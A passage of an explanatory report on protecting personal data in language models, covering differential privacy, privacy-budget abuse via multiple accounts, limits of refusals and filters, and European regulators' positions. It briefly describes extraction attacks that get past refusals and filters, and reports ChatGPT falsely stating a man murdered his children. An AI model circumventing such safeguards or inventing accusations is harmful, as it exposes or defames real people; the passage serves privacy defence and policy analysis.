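If a record never enters the system in any form, the answers can't depend on it. This is equivalent to an ε of zero for that record and requires no noise. The difficulty is finding every copy, including summaries and saved notes.

The VaultGemma team used differential privacy and also filtered out certain personal information before training. The two methods complement each other because a filter can remove an address that appears on many pages, which a privacy guarantee for each sequence doesn't protect. Filters will miss some details, though, and removing names alone isn't enough. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies showing that simple anonymisation doesn't protect people well enough, which is to be expected when a few characteristics can identify most patients.

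Separation is easier in the context window. An office assistant can check who is asking before it opens any files, and load only those that the person is allowed to read, so it has nothing to withhold from them. If the assistant has to use a passport number without revealing it, placeholders like those that Moon and colleagues tested can keep the number out of the model's input. Loading only permitted files means the assistant can't calculate the company's average salary for someone who isn't allowed to see individual salaries, but a separate tool that adds noise to payroll statistics could provide that figure.

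### Limits for users with several accounts

How well a privacy budget protects people depends on the total budget that attackers can use. If each account has a budget of 1, someone with 20 accounts can reach an ε of 20. If the system draws fresh noise for each answer, they can also ask the same question from every account and average the answers, which reduces a typical error of 10 people to about 2.5.

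A single budget for all users avoids this, but one person could use it up for everyone. The operator could verify users' identities, though users could still share their answers. A safer approach is to publish one set of noisy statistics or artificial records for everyone. The number of accounts then makes no difference, but the operator has to decide in advance which statistics the published data should preserve.

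### What refusals still contribute

Refusals stop casual disclosure, which is probably far more common than planned reconstruction. A neighbour who asks a chatbot for Anna's address will usually give up after a refusal. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests, direct requests never revealed the secret number, though their more elaborate attack often did.

Refusals also cover cases that differential privacy doesn't. If Anna's address appears on dozens of web pages, a model trained with differential privacy may still be able to state it. An assistant arranging a delivery to Anna needs her exact address, so adding noise to it isn't an option, but the assistant can still refuse to give the address to a stranger.

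Refusals mainly add work for a determined attacker, as they did when Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract a novel from GPT-4.1. Extra attempts cost money and give the operator more chances to notice the attack. But it is hard to know how long this protection will last, because once one person finds a bypass, others can copy it.

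## Do data protection authorities accept output filtering as protection?

European data protection authorities accept output filters as a way to reduce risk, but not as proof that the model behind the filter contains no personal data. The French authority goes furthest, accepting that strong enough safeguards around a model, including filters, can sometimes take the use of a chatbot outside data protection law. Neither it nor the EU's joint board limits how much someone may infer by combining many answers.

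The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an authority considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. A company can still use a model that isn't anonymous, but it needs a legal basis and must respect people's rights to see, correct and erase their data. The authorities' positions depend on this definition of personal data, so amending the definition could change their positions.

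### The European board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national authorities. In September 2024, Ireland's authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board's answer, in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), was no. Authorities have to decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in its training data:

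- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, for example by examining its weights
- someone obtains the data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

An output filter limits only what people can learn by querying the model through it. The EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model, and it tells authorities to consider the possibility of such access, including through unintended disclosure of the model. If a model has memorised a person's address, blocking that address in the company's app therefore doesn't make the model anonymous.

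A model also has to pass the test for every individual, so a low average risk isn't enough. Some models can never pass, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

Whether a means of attack is reasonably likely to be used depends on the time and money it would take, the available technology and who can use the model. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one.

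Filters matter more when an authority asks whether a company may lawfully use a model that isn't anonymous. A company can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, the processing is necessary, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The EDPB lists output filters among the extra safeguards that can tip this balance in the company's favour, even though the model still isn't anonymous.

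### France's separate test for systems

In July 2025, the French authority, CNIL, recommended "robust filters" around a model as one way to avoid processing personal data. Its detailed guidance, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), distinguishes a model from the system built around it, such as a chatbot app. Under this guidance, the GDPR applies to a model if someone could extract personal data from it by reasonably likely means. But use of the system can fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make it very unlikely that anyone could identify people through it.

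This goes further than the EDPB's opinion, which focuses on the model itself. A business using such a system could avoid GDPR duties for personal data in the model, but the model's supplier could not. CNIL recommends that the system's provider give users enough documentation to check its claim.

Under these conditions, even malicious users must have no reasonably likely way to reach or copy the model. The provider must always test the system with attacks, whereas CNIL requires such tests for most but not all models. The provider's analysis should also consider known ways around output filters. A filter that blocks only exact copies of training text would probably fail, because models often produce near-copies.

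CNIL suggests starting with easy attacks. In its example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports with direct identifiers removed. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but not from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or it can run more difficult attacks to find out whether they are.

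CNIL advises providers that pass the tests to repeat their analysis as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a breach within 72 hours, and CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model. A provider that tested properly and couldn't have foreseen the new attack may not be at fault.

Providers have no standard set of tests to run. CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with other French public bodies and researchers to build software for such tests.

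### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) took a very different position in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, because it breaks text into tokens and keeps only the statistical relationships between them. For example, it splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which isn't information about any particular Mia Müller.

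On this view, people cannot demand that a company erase their data from a model, but they can ask it to correct or delete their data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Filters then become more important, because after training the GDPR applies only to those inputs and outputs. The HmbBfDI recommended that organisations add their own filters to those supplied by the model's developer.

The argument about tokens is weak because a model can learn the order of a long series of them well enough to reproduce whole passages of a novel, or a sentence about Mia Müller. The HmbBfDI accepted that models sometimes reproduce training text, but replied that extracting it takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal. It also argued that attackers need the training data to check what they extract. But checking was hardly necessary in Nasr and colleagues' $200 attack on ChatGPT, where most of the apparent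 personal details were genuine. The HmbBfDI objected that the $200 didn't include the researchers' time and expertise.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) disagrees with Hamburg and argues that models memorise personal data, so the GDPR still applies after training. The EDPB's opinion also conflicts with Hamburg's general claim, since it accepts that personal data may remain in a model's weights.

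The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that Hamburg's commissioner abandoned the 2024 view in May 2025, at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Pesch relies on two people who attended, one of whom was on the side suing Meta. The official minutes don't record what the commissioner said.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) still relies heavily on filters in practice. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, describes an audit of LLMoin, a chatbot for public employees. The authority concluded in October 2025 that LLMoin's filters and built-in instructions sufficiently limited the risk of extracting personal data from the model, because the chatbot was for internal use by a limited group. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a chatbot open to the public.

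LLMoin also uses a denylist to carry out people's requests for correction or erasure and their objections to the use of their data. The HmbBfDI accepted this as a way to respect those rights without changing the model. However, a visible block may lead users to guess who made a request, as happened with ChatGPT.

### Blocking, correcting and erasing

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that raise the question of whether a company must do more than block an output.

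One complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 that OpenAI had broken the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb considers this insufficient, according to press coverage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. Ireland's authority now leads the case, which noyb still listed as pending in about November 2026.

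The other complaint, from 2024, is about inaccurate data and people's inability to find out what data ChatGPT processes about them. It reached the Irish authority's complaints unit in January 2025 and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

A filter could stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against Holmen, but it might miss a reworded version, and it wouldn't protect him if someone used the model without the filter. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect remains wherever the model runs. But like refusal training, it changes what the model tends to write, and some prompt might still produce the accusation. Erasure is also an awkward remedy for an invented story, because there may be no stored record to delete.

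Erasure makes more sense when a model has memorised a real fact. For example, a website might delete an old article about someone at their request, but a chatbot could still reproduce it. Pesch (2025), responding to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner (*Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*), argues that removing data from a model is usually laborious but possible, although companies claim otherwise. However, removing one person's data may make other people's easier to extract, so Pesch accepts that a filter may sometimes be the appropriate solution.

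French guidance also recognises that erasure has limits. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* refers to telling people, when they consent, that their data cannot later be erased from a model. However, the EDPB says that an authority can order a company that trained its model unlawfully to delete the training data or even the whole model, if that is proportionate.

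### Do the legal tests cover combined answers?

In principle, the legal tests cover combined answers. The EDPB asks how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data from "queries", and does not limit this to a single query. It also refers to guidance from 2014, under which data may count as anonymous if nobody can use it to single out a person, link information about them or infer something about them. Data that fails any of these criteria needs a thorough assessment of the risk of identification. A tester who checked each answer separately would miss inferences that need several answers, such as the one about Mr. X.

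But neither authority requires a company to calculate how much its permitted answers together reveal, or to stop answering at some point. The table compares their tests with differential privacy.

| Test | What must be small | Evidence | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB, for a model | The chance of obtaining anyone's training data | Documents, analysis and attack tests | None |
| CNIL, for a system | The chance of identifying anyone by using the system | Documents and attack tests | None |
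| Differential privacy | The effect of one record on all the outputs together | Mathematical proof | ε |

Attack tests provide weaker evidence than a proof. The EDPB acknowledges that passing them shows only that a model resists the attacks tested. For example, a tester who asked only directly for the secret numbers in Fairoze and colleagues' experiments would have found no problem.

CNIL and the EDPB both encourage differential privacy in training, but neither says what ε would be low enough. CNIL refers only to "acceptable levels". A low ε for each passage of text would not necessarily satisfy the EDPB's test, because the model may still reveal details that appear in many passages.

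The EDPB's opinion covers only models trained on personal data, not databases or context windows. A payroll table or a folder of staff appraisals is clearly personal data, so an employer has to comply with the GDPR when an AI assistant uses it, whatever filter the assistant has. It is less clear whether the assistant's totals are anonymous, but they probably aren't if a user could combine them to work out a colleague's salary, even if no single answer mentions that colleague.
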